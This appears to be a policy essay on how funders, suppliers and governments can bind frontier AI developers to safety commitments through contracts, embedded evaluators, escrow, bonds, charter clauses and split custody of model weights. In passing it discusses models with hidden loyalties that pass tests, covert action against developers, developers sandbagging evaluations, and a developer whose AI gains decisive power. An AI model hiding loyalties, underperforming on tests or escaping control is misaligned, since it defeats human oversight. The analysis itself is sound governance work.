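Hidden loyalties would be very hard to find by testing, because a model might behave normally until a particular moment. A contract could instead require the developer to record every change to a model's training, get approval for each change from at least two separate teams, and let an evaluator inspect the records. A missing record would then be a breach, whatever the model does. OpenAI's current outside assessments do not seem to cover this danger. The closest one examines whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions.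 A model secretly loyal to a senior executive might pass, since it would be doing what one of its developers intended.

Because people disagree about whom advanced AI should serve, a deal could also bar a developer from making its model's rules permanent until it has consulted widely. A developer might make them permanent by, for example, giving an AI system the power to block later changes. It could still write rules in the meantime, since every model needs some. People who want to build safe AI first could accept this clause because it would not delay their work, and their critics would get a place in the later decision. But a developer could hold hearings and ignore them, so an independent body should run the consultation, and the developer should have to answer the main objections in public.

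### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to see only what a developer chose to send them. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it worked from internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, ongoing "employee-like" access. They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. According to Infobae, the arrangement would include desks, badges, company computers and a right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

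Anthropic and OpenAI then had to turn these promises into contracts. On 5 October both were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its talks, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Ten days later Anthropic announced its terms with METR, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. The table compares three of the resulting agreements.

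| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, according to the pledge | Four months | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for 2027 |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers | The quality of OpenAI's own tests |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged papers or model architecture | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
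| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Nothing public about models used only internally |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes fairly close to the original pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They can also publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it hides. Other evaluators get less, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

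OpenAI's agreements are much narrower. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will study only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. The fourth organization, Goodfire, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, points out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answers that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

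Altman's pledge had no agreed definition of access, no minimum length and no penalty, so nobody could hold OpenAI to it. Investors had a chance to put it in writing during the company's autumn funding round. The terms of that round are private, but the agreements with the four assessors show no sign that any investor did.

Evaluators also need funding. Anthropic is paying Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test Anthropic's models, though Anthropic says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also sells services built on Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they examine, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house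 AI safety evaluation*. Accenture would not meet that standard. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Critics still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

None of these evaluators can stop anything. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Rosenbacke and colleagues object that a bank does not pay its supervisor, and that a bank supervisor can eventually freeze a product or block a dividend. They want an evaluator who can halt training above a stated amount of compute, the release of a model above a stated capability level, and agents that operate outside a closed test environment. A funder could supply some of this power without any new authority for the evaluator, by making its next payment to the developer depend on the evaluator's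 report.

### Five parts of a condition

Every enforceable condition needs a duty, a trigger, a verifier, a remedy and a duration. A developer that dislikes the duty can accept it but weaken one of the other parts.

| Part | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Test new models responsibly | Give the evaluator each new model for 30 days before staff use it for AI research |
| Trigger | When the developer considers a model dangerous | When training passes 10²⁶ operations or the model passes a listed test, whichever comes first |
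| Verifier | A firm that the developer chooses | An evaluator that the funder chooses and the developer cannot dismiss |
| Remedy | The parties will discuss the matter | The next payment stops at once, and the funder can cancel the rest after 90 days |
| Duration | Until the last payment | Five years after the last payment |

Remedies for a breach should escalate in steps. A funder that can only cancel the deal will not do so over a report that is a week late, and the developer knows this. But the funder must also be willing to take the last step. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which used many of its powers on Credit Suisse for years but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

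A contract should also specify what happens while the two sides dispute an alleged breach. If payments continue, the developer gains by prolonging the dispute. If they stop, the funder could invent a dispute to extract better terms. Requiring an arbitrator to decide within, say, 30 days would limit both abuses. Exceptions should also be narrow. A developer may reasonably refuse to show an evaluator its customers' private messages, but an exception for anything "commercially sensitive" could cover almost everything that matters.

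### What should set a duty off

| Trigger | Who can measure it | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Cloud company | Better algorithms make a fixed limit too high | An early alarm |
| Capability test | Independent evaluator | Tests can miss what a model can do | Safeguards and release |
| Revenue | Accountant | Says nothing about internal models | Sharing gains |
| Declared event | Whoever has the right to declare it | That party may gain or lose by declaring it | Few cases, and only with an independent judge |

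Compute is the easiest to measure before a model is finished. But if better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, and a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally capable one will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. A contract with a fixed limit would then not cover the newer model. The contract could lower the limit on a schedule, but nobody knows what the right schedule will be.

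Capability tests come closer to what people worry about, but they are less reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to make sure results show much about how a model behaves outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, says they are getting less accurate as systems become more complex. A developer could also stay below a threshold by making little effort to bring out a model's full abilities. One answer is to apply the duty unless the evaluator can rule the capability out, though this would sometimes impose safeguards on a harmless model.

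Compute thresholds and tests work best together. A deal can require the developer to call in the evaluator for a large training run, and the test results then determine what the developer must do. Rosenbacke and colleagues caution that no trigger is fully automatic, since someone still has to define it, measure it and confirm the result.

### Conditions that funders have really set

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in 2019, its licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This unusual limit was meant to serve the public by keeping the most powerful technology with a charity. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the right to decide when the company had reached AGI. However, the limit depended on a declaration, and OpenAI could gain by making it early, while Microsoft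 would lose.

The companies changed the clause when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to confirm any declaration of AGI, which improved verification. But even a confirmed declaration would no longer keep later models from Microsoft, whose rights to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. A declaration could still end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, until a further revision in 2026 reportedly made those payments independent of technical progress. A condition written for the public had become a commercial term and then lost most of its purpose, and the public had no part in either negotiation.

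The two companies had another arrangement that was more clearly about safety. OpenAI described it in 2023 as a joint board that approved either company's decision to deploy a model above a certain capability level. It did not cover training. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using the model there and later confirmed it. The arrangement set a duty to get approval and a capability level that triggered it, but apparently had no outside check on compliance and no penalty for ignoring it.

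SoftBank wrote a much more effective condition for its own benefit. In March 2025 it agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but could cut the total to $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of the year. The date was fixed, anyone could see whether the restructuring had happened, and half the money depended on it. OpenAI met the deadline, and SoftBank paid in full. The condition gave SoftBank ordinary shares in a company that could go public. It also gave more leverage to the attorneys general who had to approve the restructuring, though SoftBank didn't intend this.

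Amazon's deal with Anthropic in April 2026 had a similar structure. Amazon invested $5 billion at once and promised up to $20 billion more, tied to commercial milestones. Such milestones reward a developer for selling more and perhaps for releasing models sooner, so they would conflict with a funder's efforts to slow the developer down. Press accounts of Anthropic's large compute contracts describe minimum payments, notice periods and defaults, but no duty to have a model tested. Cloud companies' ordinary acceptable-use rules mainly protect the companies themselves from lawbreaking and scandal.

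Funders know how to tie billions of dollars to a date and a visible event, though they have done so mostly for commercial ends. These cases suggest that a lack of legal technique is not the problem.

### A $12 billion deal in eight parts

Suppose a public investment fund agrees to pay for $12 billion of a developer's compute over two years, in return for shares. It releases $1.5 billion each quarter, but only after an evaluator reports that the developer has kept its safety promises. After a bad report, the fund may cancel everything it has not yet released. After *n* releases, the amount still withheld is

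$12 billion − *n* × $1.5 billion.

| Quarter | Withheld before the report | Withheld after the release | Expected loss if the evaluator finds half of all breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.0 billion | $10.5 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 2 | $10.5 billion | $9.0 billion | $5.25 billion |
| 3 | $9.0 billion | $7.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 4 | $7.5 billion | $6.0 billion | $3.75 billion |
| 5 | $6.0 billion | $4.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
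| 6 | $4.5 billion | $3.0 billion | $2.25 billion |
| 7 | $3.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 8 | $1.5 billion | $0 | $0.75 billion |

Suppose the developer could earn an extra $4 billion by breaking a promise, for example by using a model before anyone has tested it, and could not replace the fund's money. If the evaluator always notices, the developer has reason to keep the promise until the sixth report, when $4.5 billion is at stake. Before the seventh report only $3 billion is left, and cheating pays. If the evaluator notices only half of all breaches, cheating pays from the fourth quarter. Better detection is therefore worth as much to the fund as a larger deal.

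The last release gives the fund the least leverage because it puts only $1.5 billion at risk, and once the fund has paid that, it has nothing left to withhold. By the time that release is due, the fund has also bought $10.5 billion of the developer's shares. A public cancellation would reduce their value, so the developer has another reason to doubt that the fund will act.

The fund could pay more of the money at the end. With seven releases of $1 billion and a final one of $5 billion, the developer would still lose more than it could gain by cheating on the last report, provided the evaluator noticed. But the developer would have received only $7 billion by then instead of $10.5 billion, and would have to find the other $3.5 billion elsewhere until the final payment. The fund would still lose its power after that payment, so duties that should last longer need another form of security, such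 as money in escrow.

All these figures shrink if the developer can replace the money. If another investor would supply it on terms that cost 10% more, cancellation before the first report would cost the developer $1.2 billion instead of $12 billion. Cancellation before the last report would cost $150 million, which would hardly affect a decision worth $4 billion.

### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

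If the developer chooses the evaluator, it has a strong reason to choose a lenient one. Suppose each bad report delays a payment and costs the developer $200 million, even if the fund never cancels. A strict evaluator issues a bad report one time in five, and a lenient one issues a bad report one time in fifty. Over eight reports, the developer's expected loss is $320 million with the strict evaluator and $32 million with the lenient one. The developer could pay the lenient firm far more than the strict one and still come out ahead. Evaluators who want more work will notice this, even if nobody offers a bribe. The fund might not object, since good reports support the value of its shares.

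Evaluators may hold back even when nobody pays them. METR and Redwood Research stand by the findings of their investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. But they told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Developers could also refuse them future access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment teams it has now let in.

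Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggest that different rules can help. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013 on an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors passed far fewer factories that were breaking the pollution limits, and the factories then polluted less. AI evaluation is harder than measuring pollution, and only a few organizations can do it, so choosing among them at random would give less protection. But a funder could still choose the acceptable evaluators, pay them through a pool and have a second team repeat part of the work. It could also forbid the developer to replace an evaluator before the contract ends.

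### Why accept conditions at all?

One objection to setting conditions is that a developer with enough offers can take money without them, as Anthropic could in its share sale. This holds for very burdensome demands, such as a long delay to the developer's next model. It is weaker when the demand is easy to meet or the funder offers something scarce.

A conditional offer only has to beat the developer's next best offer after subtracting the cost of the condition. Suppose the evaluator in the $12 billion deal costs the developer $200 million in staff time and delays. If the fund pays 3% more for its shares than other investors would, the developer receives about $350 million extra and should accept. A public fund or a charity may be willing to pay this premium, but the law may not allow an ordinary pension fund to do so. No plausible premium would make up for a limit on pace that cost the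 developer $5 billion.

Money is also easier to replace than scarce chips or government approval, so suppliers and officials can often ask for more than investors can.

Finally, developers will find it awkward to refuse in writing what they have already promised in public. Anthropic and OpenAI have both pledged to give evaluators employee-like access, and both signed an accord that calls for independent auditors. A funder that asks them to make these commitments contractual duties, with a verifier and a remedy, adds little to the burden of keeping them. If a developer refuses, the funder learns before it pays that the promise may not be reliable.

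Asking for too much is risky, however. A developer that rejects demanding investors may turn instead to a state that wants early access to its models, or to a supplier that wants to influence the models' answers, and the public may never learn of those conditions.

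## Making commitments hold after the pressure is gone

A funder that has made its last payment has nothing left to withhold. After that, the reliability of a developer's promises depends only on what it would lose by breaking them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made promises about very powerful AI that were backed only by their reputations, and three of these are old enough to judge.

### Three pledges without security

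In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter said OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited this clause among the features of the company's structure that encouraged good behaviour. Another such feature was a cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI gave up when it restructured in 2025.

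The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the five principles Altman (2026) published that April in *Our principles* omit the clause. He promised to be transparent about how and why OpenAI's principles change, yet gave no reason for the omission. He wrote only that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to work with other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. The blogger caput complains in *Their principles* that AGI, once the reason for OpenAI's existence, has become a footnote. It is hard to prove that OpenAI has broken the pledge, because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to building AGI.

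OpenAI made the second pledge in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI more capable than people and promised it "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said the team never got anything close to that. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips, and OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 within a year, after both its leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match each new model, with more emphasis on testing models under development.

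The wording would have made the promise hard to enforce anyway. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year or almost nothing until the fourth year. It also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total compute tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two.

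Anthropic's 2023 pledge was more detailed. The company promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, hold back new releases, or do both, if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The pledge had an exception for extreme emergencies. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic widened this exception in 2024 to cover a rival that was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026.

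Anthropic had kept some of its earlier promises. In May 2025 it introduced stronger protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, although it was not certain that the models had crossed the threshold that required them. But the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that Anthropic narrowed the matching security standard in the same month, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Two months earlier, Anthropic had dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching that level.

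Anthropic (2026) says it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February because tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done little, and no company could provide the strongest protections alone. Futurism reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it "wouldn’t actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors raced ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that binding promises can force a company to put its effort into the wrong things, because nobody can predict which precautions will matter. He also thought the old policy might have required a pause of several years, since Anthropic had no plausible way to protect its models from state-backed thieves in time.

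Critics reply that people had relied on the pledge. Thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and agrees with dropping it, but thinks Anthropic should still answer for having made the promise. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it could not back out of the policy. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, prefer an honest retreat to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, but object that it could easily have promised more in exchange, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

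Anthropic kept its policy when the precautions were manageable and changed it before they became extremely burdensome. The commitment problem predicts this, even if Anthropic's reasons were sincere. Developers do sometimes hold back without a pledge that forces them to, as OpenAI did when it paused some of Astra's training in 2026, but outsiders could not have counted on that pause.

### Six ways to bind a developer

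| Instrument | Who could undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Money or shares in escrow | The escrow agent, or a court | Months, if the developer has to sue |
| Bond forfeited on breach | The beneficiary, by not claiming it | At once |
| Rights for third parties | The two parties to the contract, unless it forbids changes | Days |
| Charter clause that needs outside consent | The outsider, or the developer through a merger or a move | Weeks to months |
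| Divided custody of models or data centres | Enough of the holders together, a thief, or a developer that trains a new model | Minutes to months |
| Duties performed now | Nobody, if the result is public; the developer, if it is an internal safeguard | Never, or within days |

Escrow changes who has to go to court. If a developer breaks an ordinary promise, the outsider has to sue while the developer carries on, but if a third party already holds the developer's money, the developer has to sue to get it back. This is why 10 in escrow could prevent the fight in the two-period example.

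A bond is a sum that a bank or insurer pays if the developer breaks its duty. American coal companies must post bonds before they mine, so that the state can restore the land if the company fails to. Some states accepted a company's own promise to pay instead, and had little security when several large coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. A third party should therefore guarantee a developer's bond. The money should also go to a party with no other interest in the dispute, since a funder that stood to collect it would have a reason to allege a breach.

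A fixed cash bond becomes a weaker incentive as the developer grows, but a bond posted in shares does not. At Anthropic's November valuation of about $1.5 trillion, $15 billion is 1% of the company. If the company's value rose to $6 trillion, a $15 billion cash bond would still be worth $15 billion, while 1% of the shares would be worth $60 billion.

A developer and its funder can agree to drop a condition meant to benefit the public, as Microsoft and OpenAI roughly did with their AGI clause. To guard against this, a contract could give a third party, such as a charity, the right to enforce the condition and require its consent to any change. The contract should also say how long the charity has to sue. Delaware law lets the parties set a period of up to 20 years if the contract is worth at least $100,000. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had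 betrayed its charitable mission. After a three-week trial in 2026, the jury found that he had missed a legal deadline, so it never decided whether he was right, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI*.

A charter clause can protect a rule from the company's own directors. Anthropic's board need only consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the company's safety policy, and five versions took effect between February and July 2026. If the charter required an outsider's consent to weaken the policy, the board could still strengthen it or correct mistakes. This would partly meet Karnofsky's objection, because the charter would specify who must agree to a change rather than lock in a threshold that might turn out to be wrong.

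The clause would have to cover mergers, transfers of the model to another company and moves to another state, such as Tesla's 2024 move of its legal home from Delaware to Texas. It should also state the duty itself, because a mission statement can change. OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission when they make decisions about safety, but *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the statement no longer includes the word "safely".

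The outsider may also consent too easily. When the news agency Reuters listed its shares in 1984, it gave a special share to a company run by trustees to help enforce a rule that nobody could own 15% or more. In 2008 the trustees let the Thomson family take about 53% of the merged Thomson Reuters in return for promises of editorial independence.

### Splitting the key

A developer can encrypt a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and divide the key among several holders. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple method in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The developer draws the line

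*y* = 7 + 3*x*

and gives each of three holders one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read off the key where *x* is 0. A single holder learns nothing, because lines through her point could lead to any key. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, but the idea is the same.

The number of holders who must agree affects both safety and reliability. Suppose each holder has a 30% chance of giving in to someone who wants to misuse the model, and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate request. If they decide independently, the chances are:

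| Who must agree | Someone gets the model wrongly | Holders block a legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 30% | 10% |
| Any two of three | 22% | 3% |
| All three | 3% | 27% |

Requiring all three keys protects much better against misuse but could block an urgent repair. If one government can threaten all three holders, their decisions are not independent, and three keys may be hardly better than one. People who fear abuse by governments should want the holders to live in different countries.

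Splitting the key also has technical limits. Computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it, so whoever controls the computers may be able to copy the model. The developer could also train a new model without splitting its key. Both problems are smaller if independent companies own some of the data centres and can switch them off, though a developer that builds its own data centres would avoid this check.

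When a developer performs a duty now, nobody has to rely on it to keep a promise later. The Superalignment team never got the compute it was promised, but in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, and anyone can still use that work. A donation or a repaired software flaw also lasts. Internal safeguards are less secure, because a developer that records every change to its models today could stop tomorrow.

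### Can a trust or foundation stand guard?

Anthropic's executives chose the first members of its trust. Under the design published in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic must brief them regularly on model training, test results and safeguards, and warn them before any step that could significantly alter the company. Since April 2026 they have also been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and reject its choice of reviewers.

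The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot veto a change to the company's safety policy, but they elect most of the directors who approve it. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge about two months before the trust's appointees became a majority of the board, so the episode doesn't show whether those directors would have resisted. Management keeps some influence over the board. Because the trust controls Anthropic, Nasdaq exempts the company from having an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to give its president, Daniela Amodei, a seat on that committee. Thezvi sees little reason to have much faith in the trust because of its membership and Anthropic's past conduct, though he would rather have it than not.

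The OpenAI Foundation, which oversees OpenAI, has a safety committee that can stop a release, which is formally a stronger power. But when the restructuring took effect in October 2025, all the Foundation's directors except the committee's chair also sat on the company's board, including Altman. If the Foundation had overruled the company, those directors would have been overruling a board they belonged to.

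OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is still the clearest case of a guardian overruling management, and it failed because the board could not keep the staff. A guardian that can block a single release has a better chance of succeeding, because employees are less likely to resign over a delay than over the loss of their chief executive. It would also need its own budget and experts, who could read internal records instead of relying on management's summaries. Neither the trust nor the foundation has publicly stopped a model.

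### Rich, far ahead or beyond reach

How well these instruments work depends on what kind of power the developer has gained.

| Instrument | Merely rich | Far ahead of rivals | Decisive capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow and bonds | Work if large enough | Weak if the lead is worth more | Fail |
| Third-party rights | Work | Often too slow | Fail |
| Charter clause | Works | Works if consent comes before the step | Fails |
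| Trust or foundation | Works if independent | Works if it can see and stop internal work | Fails |
| Divided custody | Works | Works if it covers new models and machines | May cause a delay |
| Duties performed now | Last | Last, if outsiders can check internal safeguards | Some last |

A developer whose only power is its wealth can ignore investors, but it can't ignore a court, which can freeze its accounts or order its directors to follow the charter. The main danger is that, if the penalty for breaking a commitment is fixed, the developer will break the commitment and pay the penalty.

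A developer far ahead of its rivals still has to obey a court, but it may finish a new model before the court rules. Its government may also be reluctant to enforce a judgment because it depends on the developer. Instruments that require someone's consent before the developer can act are therefore better than those that punish it afterwards.

Anthropic's current policy promises a delay if the company has, or will soon have, a model that can do or greatly speed up its researchers' work, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but it may resume earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose it is six months ahead, considers a two-month lead insignificant, and needs nine months for the safety work. If its rivals keep their pace, it may resume after four months,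 before the safety work is finished.

OpenAI's charter clause would help here, because it applies to the company that is behind. If OpenAI stopped competing and assisted Anthropic, it would not reduce Anthropic's lead, and Anthropic would have less reason to resume early. But each company judges for itself whether its promise applies. A government could ask both to let an independent panel decide, and to agree that neither board can change its promise without the panel's consent.

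Many people expect no formal commitment to survive once a developer has decisive capability. Every instrument in the table relies on people, such as a banker, a judge or a key holder, and a developer that can overpower everyone can threaten or bypass them. Shares in escrow would not help, because the developer would decide what its shareholders receive. A divided key might hold until the developer stole the missing parts or trained another model.

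Duties performed early can change who holds power when such AI arrives. If a developer has already put half its chips under the control of independent owners and helped governments and rivals defend themselves against its models, it may be unable to overpower everyone, and so would not have decisive capability. It could also train its models to refuse to help anyone seize power, including its own executives. Executives who wanted that help would first have to retrain the models, and employees might notice and object.

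This reply has weaknesses too. Sharing the strongest models makes theft and misuse more likely, and a government that controls half the chips could use them to seize power itself. Early duties also take time to carry out. If new data centres take a year and a half to deliver, a developer that has to move half its computing to independent owners must start at least that long before the danger arrives, and nobody knows when that will be.

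## Which levers to use first, and who must act together

A government, investor or compute supplier that wants a developer to take on duties early needs to know how fast each lever works and when it will stop working. The table compares the main levers. Entries in italics are judgments, and the others come from reported dates, contracts or prices.

| Lever | Holder | Reaction time | Replacement time | Cost to the holder | What would end its force |
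|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New shares | Investors | *Weeks, during a sale* | None for Anthropic in November; *months for OpenAI* | *Profit it could have made* | *Revenue that covers spending* |
| Loan conditions | Lenders | *Up to three months* | *Weeks, if others will lend* | *Small, if the borrower repays* | Repayment |
| Short cloud contract | SpaceX | 90 days | 12 to 18 months | Up to a third of its revenue | *Capacity elsewhere, or a glut* |
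| New chips | Nvidia or the US government | *Weeks for Nvidia, a year or more for a new law* | *Years* | Little while other buyers wait | *Chips from other designers* |
| Approval of a deal | State attorneys general | *None, since they only have to wait* | *No substitute* | *Little* | The approval itself |
| Emergency order | US government | One day | *No substitute for the banned sales* | Its own users lose the model | *Research that needs no customers* |
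| Government purchases | The Pentagon | Six months | About 26 hours of Anthropic's sales | About 100 days to replace two-thirds of its use | *Growth in other sales* |
| Law | EU and American states | 18 months from signing to audits in Illinois | *No substitute, except leaving* | *Later access to models, trade disputes* | *Models that change faster than courts rule* |
| Seizure | Congress and the president | *A year or more* | *No substitute* | About $1.5 trillion for Anthropic | *Decisive capability* |

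Google's and Amazon's cloud contracts are missing because neither company has much chance to add conditions until Anthropic next buys from it. The reported figures also vary in quality. The US government and the Pentagon have used their levers, so their reaction times are known. The 12 to 18 months for cloud capacity is how far ahead Anthropic usually books, but nobody knows how fast it could find machines in a crisis.

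### Start with the least spare time

A holder can rank levers by how long it can afford to wait:

spare time = months until the lever loses its force − months needed to use it.

Suppose holders are planning in December 2026. Developers could do without most outsiders in three years if research automation is fast, or in ten if it is slow. OpenAI lists its shares in nine months, and investors need three months to agree on terms. SpaceX could withdraw its computing power from Anthropic in about five months, and Anthropic would need 15 months to replace it. A federal audit law takes a year to pass and another 18 months to apply. In the last column, automation is fast, and a market fall delays OpenAI's listing by two years and leaves enough chips idle for Anthropic to replace SpaceX's computing power in two months.

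| Spare time in months | Fast automation | Slow automation | Market fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms in OpenAI's listing | 9 − 3 = 6 | 6 | 33 − 3 = 30 |
| SpaceX's notice to Anthropic | 15 − 5 = 10 | 10 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| Federal audit law | 36 − 30 = 6 | 120 − 30 = 90 | 6 |
| Emergency order | 36 | 120 | 36 |

If automation is fast, work on the listing and the law should begin at once, although the law will take effect long after the other levers. SpaceX's contract comes next, and the government can keep emergency orders in reserve. Holders who wait for an incident before using a lever will have less spare time. For example, a two-month delay in recognizing a problem, like OpenAI's in 2026, would cut SpaceX's spare time from ten months to eight.

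If AI research is automated slowly, legislators can wait for better testing methods. Contract dates stay the same, so they become the most urgent. Export controls on China also cannot wait, because Chinese chipmakers may catch up even if automation is slow.

After a market fall, SpaceX could no longer hurt Anthropic much by leaving. Investors and lenders would have more time and more power, since a developer short of cash will accept conditions that Anthropic could ignore in November. They should have their terms ready, because such a developer may need money within weeks. A government should also prepare terms, in case a failing developer asks it for a rescue, as General Motors did.

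### Two investors and one deal

Suppose a developer offers a deal that will earn its investors $10 billion, and either of two investors could fund it alone. If both offer the same terms, they split the deal equally. An outside safety test would cost each of them $1 billion in profit. Without the test, each can expect to lose $2 billion from accidents that damage other companies it owns. If only one insists on the test, the developer takes all its money from the other.

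| Gain in billions of dollars | B insists | B does not insist |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | A: 4, B: 4 | A: −2, B: 8 |
| **A does not insist** | A: 8, B: −2 | A: 3, B: 3 |

A does better by not insisting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So each ends up with $3 billion, although both would have preferred the test and $4 billion each.

The dilemma disappears if the developer needs money from both investors. Either one can then force it to accept the test, as a single fund could when there was barely enough money. A conditional pledge between investors could also help. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest one for developers, whose promises about pace would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed, as many treaties do. If A signs such a pledge and B does not, A is free to drop the test and still gets 3 instead of −2. If both sign, each gets 4. But the pledge has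 to include every investor who could fund the deal, or a third investor will take the deal.

Investors may also prefer to skip the test together. If accidents mostly hurt other people and cost each investor only $0.2 billion, each would earn $4.8 billion without the test and $4 billion with it. Better coordination among investors would then not improve safety, and somebody who represents the people at risk would have to insist on the test.

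States have a similar problem when they compete for data centres and jobs. Most have little to withhold. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, according to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, and all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) argues that other states can still use their markets to influence how companies deploy models and what developers must prove about them. A developer would find it much harder to leave all of those markets than to leave any one of them.

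### Common terms and common laws

The simplest remedy is for large funds to write the same minimum conditions into every deal. Rosenbacke and colleagues want funds, insurers, cloud companies and customers to require independent supervision before doing business with a developer. They also want funds to publish which developers have disclosed who can stop a dangerous system, and to vote accordingly. Votes would achieve little at Anthropic, where the founders hold most of them, so funds would have to attach the conditions to new investment. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that such contracts would bind only developers willing to sign them.

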